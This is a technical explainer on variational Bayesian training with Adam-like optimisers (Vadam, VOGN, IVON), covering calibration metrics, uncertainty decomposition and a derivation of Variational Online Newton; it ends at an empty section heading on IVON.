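# Variational Bayesian Training with Adam-Style Updates and Calibrated Uncertainty in Neural Networks

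## What it means for a network to know how uncertain it is

Variational Bayesian training learns a probability distribution for each weight in a neural network, whereas ordinary training learns a single number. The distribution is usually a Gaussian, so each weight has a mean and a standard deviation. Several optimisers, including Vadam, VOGN and IVON, learn both with updates that closely resemble those of Adam, the standard optimiser in much of deep learning. The approach works on fairly large models. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) used IVON to train a GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights from scratch, with nearly the same amount of computation as AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

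The extra learned numbers are meant to give a better account of uncertainty. A user can draw several networks from the learned distribution, run all of them on the same input and see how much their predictions differ.

### Why one set of weights is not enough

An image classifier outputs one probability for each of its classes, and the largest of these is its confidence. The probabilities must add up to one, so the classifier cannot output "none of these". *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network was then tested on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, for which every possible answer is wrong. Its mean confidence was 0.80 on SVHN and 0.95 on CIFAR-10's test images.

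The explanation for overconfidence is partly geometric. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the class scores are linear in the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays inside one region, where the gaps between the class scores keep growing. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives one class a probability approaching 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction. Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not directly cover real images, but overconfidence also appears close to the data. In a toy example in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), an ordinary network is overconfident everywhere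 except very near the boundary between the classes.

The other part concerns what training leaves undetermined. Training finds weights that do well on the training examples, but in a large network many other settings would do about as well. Nothing forces these settings to agree about a house number, because no training example resembled one. The finished network contains only one of them, so if it gives "ship" a probability of 0.80, that figure doesn't show how many equally good settings would have given 0.80 to "truck". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that a single vector of class probabilities assumes precise knowledge of how inputs map to outputs, so it can express noise in the labels but not doubt about the mapping.

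### Prior, posterior and predictive average

Bayesian statistics keeps the alternatives and weights them. It begins with a *prior*, p(θ), a distribution over the weights θ that the modeller chooses before seeing any data. For neural networks this is commonly a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights much as weight decay does. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that weights θ give to the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*:

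p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator only makes the posterior integrate to one. Two settings of the weights that fit the data equally well and have the same prior density also have the same posterior density.

A one-parameter example makes it easier to see how data change a posterior. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses the equivalent of a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.35. The posterior over the bias still looks much like the prior after one toss, but it is a narrow spike at 0.35 after 10,000.

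To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages over the posterior instead of picking a winner:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ)

The right-hand side is the practical version, called posterior averaging. It is the average of the probabilities the network predicts with each of M randomly drawn sets of weights θₘ.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a deep network. Variational optimisers approximate it with a Gaussian over each weight, with mean m and standard deviation σ. They fit these Gaussians by minimising the variational objective, which trades off expected loss against divergence from the prior. In the literature on these optimisers, "posterior" usually means this fitted approximation. Posterior averaging averages the predictions of M networks sampled from it, which takes M forward passes. The mean network, with every weight set to m, takes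 only one pass but discards σ.

### Adam in three lines

Learning σ as well as m sounds as though it would need new machinery, but Adam already contains most of it. In the algorithm that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, each step computes the gradient ĝ of the loss on a small batch of examples and then, separately for every weight, updates three quantities:

- running gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ
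- running squared gradient: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ²
- scaled step: θ ← θ − αg / (√v + ε)

Adam's suggested defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient start at zero, so they are too close to zero at first. To correct this, Adam divides each average by 1 − βᵗ at step t before using it, with β₁ for the gradient and β₂ for the squared gradient.

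Dividing by √v makes the step insensitive to the scale of the gradient. A weight moves by about α per step whether its gradient is always 2 or always 200. If the gradient flips between +1 and −1, the weight hardly moves, because g stays near zero while v stays near 1. Kingma and Ba call the ratio g/√v a signal-to-noise ratio and note that v approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. Adam therefore already stores one number per weight that is related to how precisely the data determine that weight, but ordinary training discards it at the end. Variational optimisers keep a related number, the curvature estimate h, and use it to compute σ.

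### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy ignores the probabilities a network assigns to its predictions, so it cannot be used to check whether any of this helps. The most familiar check is *calibration*. In a well-calibrated network, for example, nine in ten predictions made with confidence 0.9 are right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

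Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The other 40 have confidence 0.6, and 24 of those are right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

ECE is easy to read but crude. As Haußmann and colleagues note, it depends on the choice of groups and can hide failures within them. It also doesn't measure whether predictions are useful. For example, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless.

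Two other scores are computed from the whole set of probabilities. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) averages −log of the probability given to the right answer, so a confident mistake raises it sharply. The *Brier score* averages the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. For both, lower is better, and both are *proper*, meaning no forecaster can improve the expected score by stating anything other than the true probabilities. If the 100 predictions above are choices between two classes, their NLL (with natural logarithms) is 0.596 and their Brier score is 0.396. Lowering the overconfident 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the ECE to zero, the NLL to 0.569 and the Brier score to 0.384.

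That correction does not help a system that may decline to answer. In *selective prediction*, the network answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Its performance is measured by *coverage at a given risk*, which is the largest share of inputs it can answer while keeping the error rate among its answers no higher than a set limit. In the example, answering only the 60 more confident cases gives an error rate of 20 per cent, so coverage at 20 per cent risk is 60 per cent. Coverage at 5 per cent risk is zero. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 changes neither figure, because the same 60 cases still have the highest confidence.

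The same thing happens with real models. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested an IVON-trained model on NLVR2, a task of judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. Temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by one constant fitted on held-out data, cut the mean network's ECE from 5.92 to 1.21 percentage points. Coverage at 0.5 per cent risk stayed at 8.5 per cent, because with only two answers, dividing every score by the same constant cannot change which inputs rank as doubtful. Averaging four sampled networks can change that ranking. It raised coverage to 14.0 per cent, though the ECE was much higher than with temperature scaling, at 3.93. The standard errors on those coverage figures are around 2.7 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

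### Two kinds of uncertainty

After 10,000 tosses of a biased coin, an observer knows its bias almost exactly but still cannot be sure how the next toss will land. The remaining uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Uncertainty about the bias, which the tosses nearly eliminated, is *epistemic*. Haußmann and colleagues stress that the division depends partly on the model. For example, a physicist who tracked every movement of the coin could predict some of what the observer treats as noise.

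For a classifier, the usual way to separate the two starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. In bits it is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even choice between two. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two terms:

total entropy = average entropy of each sampled network + mutual information

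The average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty. *Mutual information* stands for epistemic uncertainty; *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the weights. It is zero when all the sampled networks give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Take two networks sampled from the posterior and a choice between classes A and B:

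| Probability of A from each network | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of each network | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The averaged prediction is the same in both rows, and only the individual predictions differ. In the top row the networks disagree, which more data might resolve, while in the bottom row they all predict a toss-up. With a single set of weights, the epistemic term is zero by construction, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes of its own single-network baseline.

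The decomposition is exact, but its terms correspond only loosely to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the average-entropy term can be read as aleatoric only if each sampled network is well calibrated. These optimisers usually learn a mean-field Gaussian posterior, which treats the weights as independent. Such a posterior can push unresolved epistemic uncertainty into the average-entropy term and leave the mutual information too low. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), which splits variance instead of entropy, accordingly treats "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as operational labels for two computed quantities.

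*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also collects objections to mutual information. One is that it does not peak under complete ignorance. If the sampled networks' predictions spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, their mutual information is only about 0.28 bits, roughly half that of the pair at 0.9 and 0.1. The paper instead uses the variance of each class's probability across the sampled networks, which is 0.16 for the top row of the table and zero for the bottom one. Both measures separate the two rows, and the choice between them matters less than having several predictions to compare.

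### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A well-calibrated network is not necessarily less confident on inputs unlike its training data. ECE is an average over test inputs, which normally come from the same source as the training data. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of objects such as ships and trucks, could have an ECE of zero on the CIFAR-10 test set and still give a confidence of 0.99 to every image in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

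Hein and colleagues showed that a network's confidence on unfamiliar images can change greatly while its confidence on familiar ones stays the same. They retrained their CIFAR-10 network with an extra penalty for confidence on noise images. Mean confidence on images of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, while confidence on CIFAR-10 test images stayed at 0.95 and the error rate barely changed. The two networks would therefore have been hard to distinguish by testing them only on familiar images. The improvement did not extend to all unfamiliar images. Mean confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training set, was 0.76 before and after retraining.

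Bayesian methods can also give miscalibrated intervals. In a one-dimensional regression test, Haußmann and colleagues compared four ways of producing prediction intervals, including a mean-field Bayesian network. Inside the range of the training data, all four sets of intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When the test also included points outside that range, all four contained it too often or too rarely.

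Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which label to assign, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. Conversely, an ordinary training image that contains two labelled objects should produce high uncertainty. The argument also applies to epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the classifier sees more cats and dogs, even though aeroplanes remain just as foreign to the task. This is a strong case against treating mutual information as an out-of-distribution detector by definition. Sampled networks may still often disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but how often they do has to be tested by experiment.

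Abstaining and detecting unfamiliar inputs need to be tested in separate experiments, because a measure of uncertainty can rank differently on the two tasks. Wang and colleagues computed six measures of epistemic uncertainty from the same sets of predictions and tried each on both tasks. One measure was the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that the range of sampled predictions allows. It ranked last of the six for abstaining on CIFAR-10, but on the same networks it ranked second for detecting Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

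## Deriving an Adam-style update from the variational objective

Vadam, VOGN and IVON all minimise the variational objective, and their resemblance to Adam follows from how they do it. As Shen and colleagues write it, the objective for a distribution q over the weights θ is

L(q) = λ E_q[ℓ̄(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

ℓ̄ is the average loss over the N training examples, E_q is the average over networks sampled from q, and p is the prior. With a mean-field Gaussian, training means choosing m and σ for each weight. We use λ for the effective sample size, but some of the original papers use it for the precision of the prior.

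### Expected loss and divergence

The expected loss is low when most of the sampled networks fit the data, not only the one at the centre. Minimising it alone would usually shrink σ to zero, because any spread in the weights around a minimum of the loss raises the average loss.

The second term prevents that. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of ln(q/p), which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with precision s₀, where precision means one divided by the variance. Each weight then contributes

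KL = ½[s₀(m² + σ²) − 1 − ln(s₀σ²)]

The m² term is ordinary weight decay. The logarithmic term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the penalty on a posterior that collapses to a point is infinite. The σ² term keeps the spread finite when the data provide no information about a weight. Dividing the objective by λ turns the prior precision s₀ into the weight-decay constant δ = s₀/λ.

The two terms can also be read as message lengths, as in Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011). In this reading, a sender transmits the training labels to someone who already has the inputs and the prior. The expected loss, summed over the examples, is the length of the message that encodes the labels with the network's help. The divergence is the length of the message that describes the network's weights. A weight specified only roughly takes fewer digits to send, so a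 wide posterior shortens this second message.

As Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) set out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, if λ equals N and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the objective L(q) differs only by a constant from the divergence between q and the exact Bayesian posterior. Minimising L(q) over all distributions would therefore return the exact posterior, while restricting q to independent Gaussians returns the one closest to it in this divergence, which may still be a poor match. Other values of λ change the target, and λ then acts as a temperature.

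### Gradient descent on means and standard deviations

The obvious way to minimise L(q) is to treat m and σ as two sets of parameters and run gradient descent on both. Graves did this in 2011 for a small speech-recognition network with 139,536 weights, sampling one set of weights for each training utterance. The network with learned means and variances reached a phoneme error rate of 23.8 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for ordinary maximum-likelihood training. However, it took 384 passes through the data, compared with 44 for the ordinary network, and its error curves were noisier.

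Blundell and colleagues' version, Bayes by Backprop, became the standard form of the direct route. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a standard normal number ε for each weight and set θ = m + σε.
2. Run the network with weights θ and compute the usual gradient ĝ by backpropagation.
3. Use ĝ as the data's contribution to the gradient for m, and ĝε as its contribution to the gradient for σ. Add the prior's contributions and take a step on each.

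To keep σ positive, the method stores an unconstrained number r and sets σ = ln(1 + eʳ). One backward pass computes the gradients for both parameters. These gradients are unbiased, meaning they equal the true gradients on average. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the results were comparable to those of dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training.

The method did not scale to large networks, partly because of memory. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam*, point out that the number of parameters doubles and that an adaptive optimiser must then keep scaling vectors for both halves. With Adam, this means storing six numbers per weight instead of three.

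The gradient for σ is also very noisy. Suppose the loss along one weight is ½(θ − 2)², with m = 0 and σ = 0.1. The gradient at a sampled weight is −2 + 0.1ε, and multiplying by ε gives −2ε + 0.1ε². This product has a mean of 0.1, the correct gradient for σ, but a standard deviation of about 2. Averaging about 400 samples would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the size of the gradient itself.

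Shen and colleagues also list possible causes that others have proposed, including badly chosen temperatures and priors, but no experiment has settled how much each contributes. Swaroop reports in *Natural-Gradient Variational Inference 2* that Bayes by Backprop could not scale to ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs, even with ten times the training time of VOGN.

### Measuring a step by how much the distribution changes

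Another weakness of plain gradient descent is that it measures a step by how far the parameters move, regardless of how much the distribution changes. Moving a Gaussian's mean by 0.1 hardly changes the distribution if the standard deviation is 1, but if the standard deviation is 0.01, the new distribution barely overlaps the old one. The KL divergence between old and new is 0.005 in the first case and 50 in the second.

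A *natural gradient* corrects for this by measuring each step as the divergence between the old and new distributions. It is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix of q, which describes how fast q changes with its parameters. For the mean of a Gaussian, the Fisher information is 1/σ², so the natural gradient is σ² times the ordinary one. For the same ordinary gradient, weights that the data determine more precisely therefore take smaller steps.

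*Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (Khan, 2025) shows that natural gradients are an inherent part of solving the variational problem. When q is a Gaussian or another exponential-family distribution, its parameters at any optimum must satisfy an equation that contains the inverse Fisher matrix. Bayes by Backprop must therefore also solve this equation, though indirectly. Khan compares this to linear regression, where Newton's method and gradient descent solve the same system of equations in different numbers of steps. The argument concerns speed, and is no reason to expect a better posterior from natural gradients once both methods have converged to the same optimum.

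### Variational Online Newton

The derivation needs only calculus, and one weight is enough to show it. It follows *Natural-Gradient Variational Inference 1* (Swaroop, 2021), with the symbols changed to match the objective above.

Begin with the gradients of the expected loss. Since θ = m + σε, a small change in m shifts every sample equally, so

∂E_q[ℓ̄]/∂m = E_q[ℓ̄′(θ)]

The derivative with respect to σ is E_q[ℓ̄′(θ)ε]. For a standard normal ε, integration by parts gives E[εf(ε)] = E[f′(ε)], which turns this into σE_q[ℓ̄″(θ)]. A derivative with respect to σ² is the derivative with respect to σ divided by 2σ, and therefore

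∂E_q[ℓ̄]/∂σ² = ½E_q[ℓ̄″(θ)]

These two identities, known as Bonnet's and Price's theorems, are where second-order information enters. Asking how the expected loss responds to more spread is the same as asking how curved the loss is. Adding the derivatives of the divergence gives the gradients of the full objective:

∂L/∂m = λ(E_q[ℓ̄′] + δm)

∂L/∂σ² = ½[λ(E_q[ℓ̄″] + δ) − 1/σ²]

Next comes the natural gradient. One can describe a Gaussian by its *natural parameters*, m/σ² and −1/(2σ²), or by its *expectation parameters*, the averages of θ and θ², which are m and m² + σ². For the exponential family, the natural gradient in the first set equals the ordinary gradient in the second, so there is no Fisher matrix to compute or invert. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the average of θ² is ∂L/∂σ², and the gradient with respect to the average of θ is ∂L/∂m − 2m ∂L/∂σ². A descent step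 of size ρ on the natural parameters then simplifies to

1/σ² ← 1/σ² + 2ρ ∂L/∂σ²

m ← m − ρσ² ∂L/∂m

where the second line uses the new σ². Substituting the gradient into the first line gives

1/σ² ← (1 − ρ)(1/σ²) + ρλ(E_q[ℓ̄″] + δ)

The precision is thus a running average of curvature plus weight decay, multiplied by λ. Nobody had to put the running average in by hand, as the designers of Adam did. If h denotes the running average of the curvature alone, then 1/σ² = λ(h + δ), or

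σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ))

The step on the mean becomes

m ← m − ρ(E_q[ℓ̄′] + δm)/(h + δ)

Here λ cancels, so for given h and δ it affects the mean only through σ, which sets the spread of the sampled weights around m.

Everything up to this point is exact for a Gaussian q. To obtain a usable algorithm, Khan and colleagues replaced each average over q with a single sample and the full dataset with a mini-batch. The result is Variational Online Newton:

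- sampled weights: θ = m + σε
- curvature estimate: h ← (1 − ρ)h + ρĥ
- scaled step: m ← m − α(ĝ + δm)/(h + δ)
- standard deviation: σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

The mini-batch gradient ĝ and the second-derivative estimate ĥ are both computed from the sampled weights θ. Strictly, α and ρ should be equal. Swaroop notes that using different values does not change the algorithm's fixed points, although it may change which local minimum training reaches. Replacing ĝ with a running average of gradients adds momentum. The optimiser then stores three numbers per weight, as Adam does, because it can recompute σ from h when needed.

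| | Adam | Variational Online Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at which the gradient is computed | current weights | a sample from the posterior |
| Quantity in the running average | squared gradient | second derivative |
| Divisor of the step | √v + ε | h + δ |
| Standard deviation of each weight | none | 1/√(λ(h + δ)) |

This form of the algorithm can fail because the loss of a neural network is not convex. Its second derivative can be negative, and if h + δ falls below zero, the variance σ² is negative too. Second derivatives also take a lot of computation in a large network. VOGN, Vadam and IVON differ mainly in how they estimate curvature with less computation and keep it positive.

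Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, show that the same natural-gradient step produces many other algorithms when q belongs to a different family. A Gaussian with fixed variance gives gradient descent. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix gives Newton's method, provided one sets ρ to 1 and evaluates the derivatives at the mean instead of averaging them. A distribution over weights that can only be +1 or −1 gives a method for training binary networks. They state that they are not claiming these algorithms work well because they can be derived from the rule. The derivation shows that a small change turns an Adam-like update into Bayesian inference, or the reverse, but it does not explain why Adam works well.

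### Why the square root disappears

Adam divides by √v and Variational Online Newton divides by h + δ because their running averages contain different quantities. Adam's v averages squared gradients, so √v has the scale of a gradient, and dividing by it leaves a step of about α. Variational Online Newton's h averages second derivatives, which have the units of a gradient divided by a weight. Dividing a gradient by a second derivative gives the Newton step, which is the distance in weight space to the bottom of the parabola that matches the local slope and curvature. Dividing by √h would not give this distance.

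Rescaling a weight shows the difference between the Newton and Adam steps. Suppose we store u = θ/10 instead of θ. The gradient becomes 10 times larger and the curvature 100 times larger, so the Newton step in u is a tenth of the step in θ and moves θ by the same amount as before. Adam's step in u is still about α, so it moves θ ten times as far as before.

Adam has a practical reason for taking a square root, because it squares the gradient of a whole mini-batch, which approximates curvature much more crudely than VOGN's averages of per-example squares. Swaroop suggests that VOGN's better approximation is likely why it can do without the root. Vadam keeps the root in its update to the mean as an extra approximation. This changes the path of training but not the condition that defines the solution for m, because the step is still zero on average exactly where E_q[ℓ̄′] + δm is zero. The square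 root in the formula for σ is unrelated to Adam's and only converts a variance into a standard deviation.

### Checking the formula on linear regression

Linear regression is a good test because its posterior can be computed exactly. In the model y = θx + noise, the noise has variance 1 and the prior on θ has precision 1. There are 100 data points, whose squared inputs average 1. The loss for each point is ½(y − θx)², so the average loss has curvature 1 everywhere.

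The textbook posterior precision is the sum of the squared inputs plus the prior precision, which is 100 + 1 = 101, so the variance is 1/101. In the variational formula, λ = 100, h = 1 and δ = 1/100, which gives

σ² = 1/(100 × (1 + 0.01)) = 1/101

The mean also agrees. If the least-squares estimate of θ is 2, the exact posterior mean is 200/101, or about 1.98. Starting from m = 0 with ρ = 1, the expected gradient is −2 and the first step moves m to 2/1.01, which is also 200/101. Khan proves more generally that when the exact posterior belongs to the same family as q, one natural-gradient step with ρ = 1 is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule, wherever training starts.

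If we add a second weight whose input is always zero, the data provide no information about it. Its curvature is 0, and the formula correctly gives the prior variance, σ² = 1/(100 × 0.01) = 1. Ignoring the geometry slows convergence for this pair of weights. Plain gradient descent on L(q) needs a learning rate below 2/101 for the first mean to remain stable. At a rate of 0.01, the error in the second mean shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and takes about 460 steps to fall by 99 per cent. With natural gradients and ρ = 0.1, both errors shrink by 10 per cent per step once h has settled, so the same reduction takes 44 steps. Running the direct method with Adam would narrow this gap but require the extra memory described above.

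The agreement is exact because the loss is quadratic and the two weights do not interact. Neither condition holds in a neural network, so there the formula describes the best Gaussian with independent weights, and its σ can differ considerably from the spread of the exact posterior.

### How weight noise moves the mean

In the regression example, sampling the weights had no effect on the final mean. For other losses it does, and a second-order expansion around m shows how. The first-order term averages to zero because ε has mean zero, and the terms that pair two different weights vanish because the weights are independent. What remains is

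E_q[ℓ̄(θ)] ≈ ℓ̄(m) + ½ Σ σ² × (curvature at m)

with a sum over the weights. The added term is a penalty on curvature, and it is heaviest for the weights with the largest variance. For a quadratic loss the curvature is the same everywhere, so the penalty cannot move the mean, which is why the regression check came out exactly.

A loss that is steeper on one side of its minimum can shift the optimal mean toward the gentler side. For example, ℓ̄(θ) = e^θ − θ has its minimum at 0 and rises much faster to the right than to the left. Its exact average under a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ is e^(m + σ²/2) − m, which for fixed σ is smallest at m = −σ²/2. With σ = 0.5, the optimal mean is −0.125, and the second-order approximation gives a similar value of −0.118. Khan and Rue draw the same situation as a minimum beside a wall, with the Bayesian solution farther from the wall.

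The penalty can also affect which of two separate minima is preferred. Suppose they fit almost equally well and lie equally far from zero, but one has curvature 100 and the other curvature 1, with λ = 100 and δ = 0.01. Because σ adapts, the standard deviation is about ten times smaller at the sharper minimum, which makes the two curvature penalties nearly equal. But the divergence term is larger for the narrower Gaussian by about ln 10, or 2.3, so the sharper minimum is preferred only if its average loss is lower by more than 0.023. These differences add up over many weights.

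This follows algebraically whenever σ is small enough for the expansion to be accurate, but the algebra doesn't establish whether it helps on new data. Many researchers think that flat minima generalise better, but Khan and Rue describe the presence of sharp and flat minima in deep learning as a hypothesis. Graves's speech experiment offers some direct evidence that the noise itself is useful. Adding fixed noise to every weight, with effectively no prior, cut the error rate from 27.1 to 25.4 per cent, and learning both the prior and each weight's noise level cut it to 23.8 per cent.

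Another account of the same noise concerns labels. Label smoothing is a training technique that replaces each hard label with a softer one, such as 0.95 in place of 1, by the same amount for every example. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, show that weight noise acts as a change of label that varies from one example to the next. Their exact result is for logistic regression, which turns a score f into a probability s(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The ordinary gradient for an example with label y is proportional to s(f) − y. With weight noise, s(f) gives way to its average over q. The effect is the same as training the mean weights without noise on the altered label

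y + s(f) − E_q[s(f)]

where f in the middle term is the score at the mean weights. Suppose that score is 2 and the weight noise gives it a standard deviation of 1. Then s(f) is 0.881 and its average is 0.845, so the label shifts by 0.036. If the true label is 0, the model is currently wrong about this example, and the label softens from 0 to 0.036. If the label is 1, it becomes 1.036, which is the opposite of smoothing. Training then pushes a correct score further from the decision boundary, where noise does less harm. "Smoothing" is therefore an accurate name only for the examples that the model currently gets wrong. Wrongly labelled examples tend to be among them, at least until the model memorises them.

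The shift is zero for a score of 0, largest for scores slightly above or below 0, and negligible for scores far from the boundary. It also grows with the variance of the score. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues found the largest label noise on oddly drawn digits and the smallest on regular ones. A second theorem extends the result to a Newton-style update with learned variances. For neural networks, they use a first-order approximation with one sampled set of weights. The shift under this approximation is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it is closer to random jitter in the labels than to a steady softening.

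Yang and colleagues' experiments with mislabelled data are still encouraging. On CIFAR-100, with 20 per cent of the labels switched to the next class, IVON beat the best setting of label smoothing by 9.1 percentage points of accuracy. It beat sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst small perturbation of the weights, by 13.3 points. On Clothing1M, a million product photographs with naturally occurring label errors, IVON outperformed label smoothing and roughly matched sharpness-aware minimisation. Fixing the variances made IVON worse on all three corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, so the learned σ matters. These results are good evidence that IVON tolerates bad labels, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because weight noise also disturbs the network's internal features, as the paper acknowledges, and no experiment isolated the part of the noise's effect that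 acts on the labels.

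## Choosing the curvature estimate: Vadam, VOGN and IVON

Variational Online Newton needs an estimate ĥ of the loss's second derivative for every weight at every step. Vadam, VOGN and IVON each build ĥ from gradients in a different way, without computing second derivatives. For a batch of M examples, let gᵢ be the gradient on example i and ĝ their average, computed at sampled weights θ = m + σε.

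| Optimiser | Curvature sample ĥ |
|---|---|
| Vadam (2018) | ĝ², the square of the average gradient |
| VOGN (2018–2019) | the average of gᵢ² over the batch |
| IVON (2024) | ĝ(θ − m)/σ² |

Errors in ĥ pass directly into the posterior, because σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)). If h is a quarter of its correct value and δ is negligible, σ is twice as large as it should be.

### Vadam: squaring the batch gradient

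Vadam stays closest to Adam. In the notation used so far, Khan and colleagues give it these updates:

- sampled weights: θ = m + σε, with σ = 1/√(λ(v + δ))
- running gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)(ĝ + δm)
- running squared gradient: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ²
- scaled step: m ← m − αg/(√v + δ)

The last line uses Adam's usual corrections for averages that start at zero. Unlike Adam, Vadam adds noise to the weights before computing the gradient, adds the prior term δm, and replaces Adam's small constant with δ. Adam's v takes the place of h, so changing a few lines turns an existing Adam implementation into Vadam.

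The weakness is that gradients of opposite sign cancel before Vadam squares them. Suppose a batch has four examples whose gradients for one weight are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Their average is 0, so ĝ² is 0, although the average of their squares is 1. Khan and colleagues worked out the size of this effect for batches of M examples drawn at random from N:

E[ĝ²] = w × (average squared per-example gradient) + (1 − w) × (full-data gradient)²

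where w = (N − M)/(M(N − 1)), which is close to 1/M unless the batch is a large share of the data. Near a minimum the full-data gradient is almost zero, so ĝ² is on average about M times smaller than the average squared per-example gradient. With batches of 128 from 50,000 examples, v is then about 128 times too small, and σ is about 11 times too wide for any weight whose v still dominates δ. If the batch is the whole dataset, ĝ² is simply the squared gradient and contains no second-order information.

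Multiplying ĝ² by M would remove most of the bias near a minimum. Elsewhere it would add M − 1 times the squared full-data gradient, so the estimate could instead be far too large early in training. Training on one example at a time removes the bias completely, but Khan and colleagues warn that this may require a small learning rate and converge slowly.

### VOGN: squaring each example's gradient

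VOGN uses the Variational Online Newton updates with ĥ set to the average of the squared per-example gradients, gᵢ². This average is never negative, so h stays positive if it starts positive. The step divides by h + δ, without a square root.

The average of squared gradients, known in this literature as the Gauss–Newton approximation, still only approximates the curvature. If a logistic regression model predicts label y = 1 with probability p, the gradient for a weight with input x is (p − y)x and the second derivative is p(1 − p)x². The estimate is right when labels occur as often as the model predicts, because (p − y)² then averages p(1 − p).

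An overfitted model breaks that condition. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every training example, then for x = 1 the squared gradient is 0.01 and the true curvature is 0.09. At a probability of 0.99, the values are 0.0001 and 0.0099. The estimate goes from 9 times too small to 99 times too small, even though its absolute error falls from 0.08 to 0.0098. Khan and colleagues expect the approximation error to shrink as the fit improves, but the width of the posterior depends on the ratio until δ dominates. VOGN can therefore make the posterior too wide when a network memorises its training data, although weight noise makes memorisation harder.

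The main objection to VOGN is how much time and memory it can take. Deep-learning libraries add up gradients across the batch during backpropagation and don't normally keep the individual ones VOGN needs. Storing them all for a network with 10 million weights and a batch of 128 would take 1.28 billion numbers. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, 2019) describes a more efficient implementation that avoids this storage. With it, VOGN usually took two to five times as long to run as Adam.

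VOGN has also trained networks on ImageNet, using batches of 4,096 images spread over 128 GPUs. At that batch size, Vadam's curvature estimate would be about 4,000 times too small near a minimum. This version of VOGN sets the initial h to the average squared gradient on the first batch. It also adds a constant, called external damping, to h + δ to stop the noise and the steps from becoming too large. Different GPUs can draw different weight samples, so averaging their results also reduces the sampling noise.

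### IVON: multiplying the gradient by the perturbation

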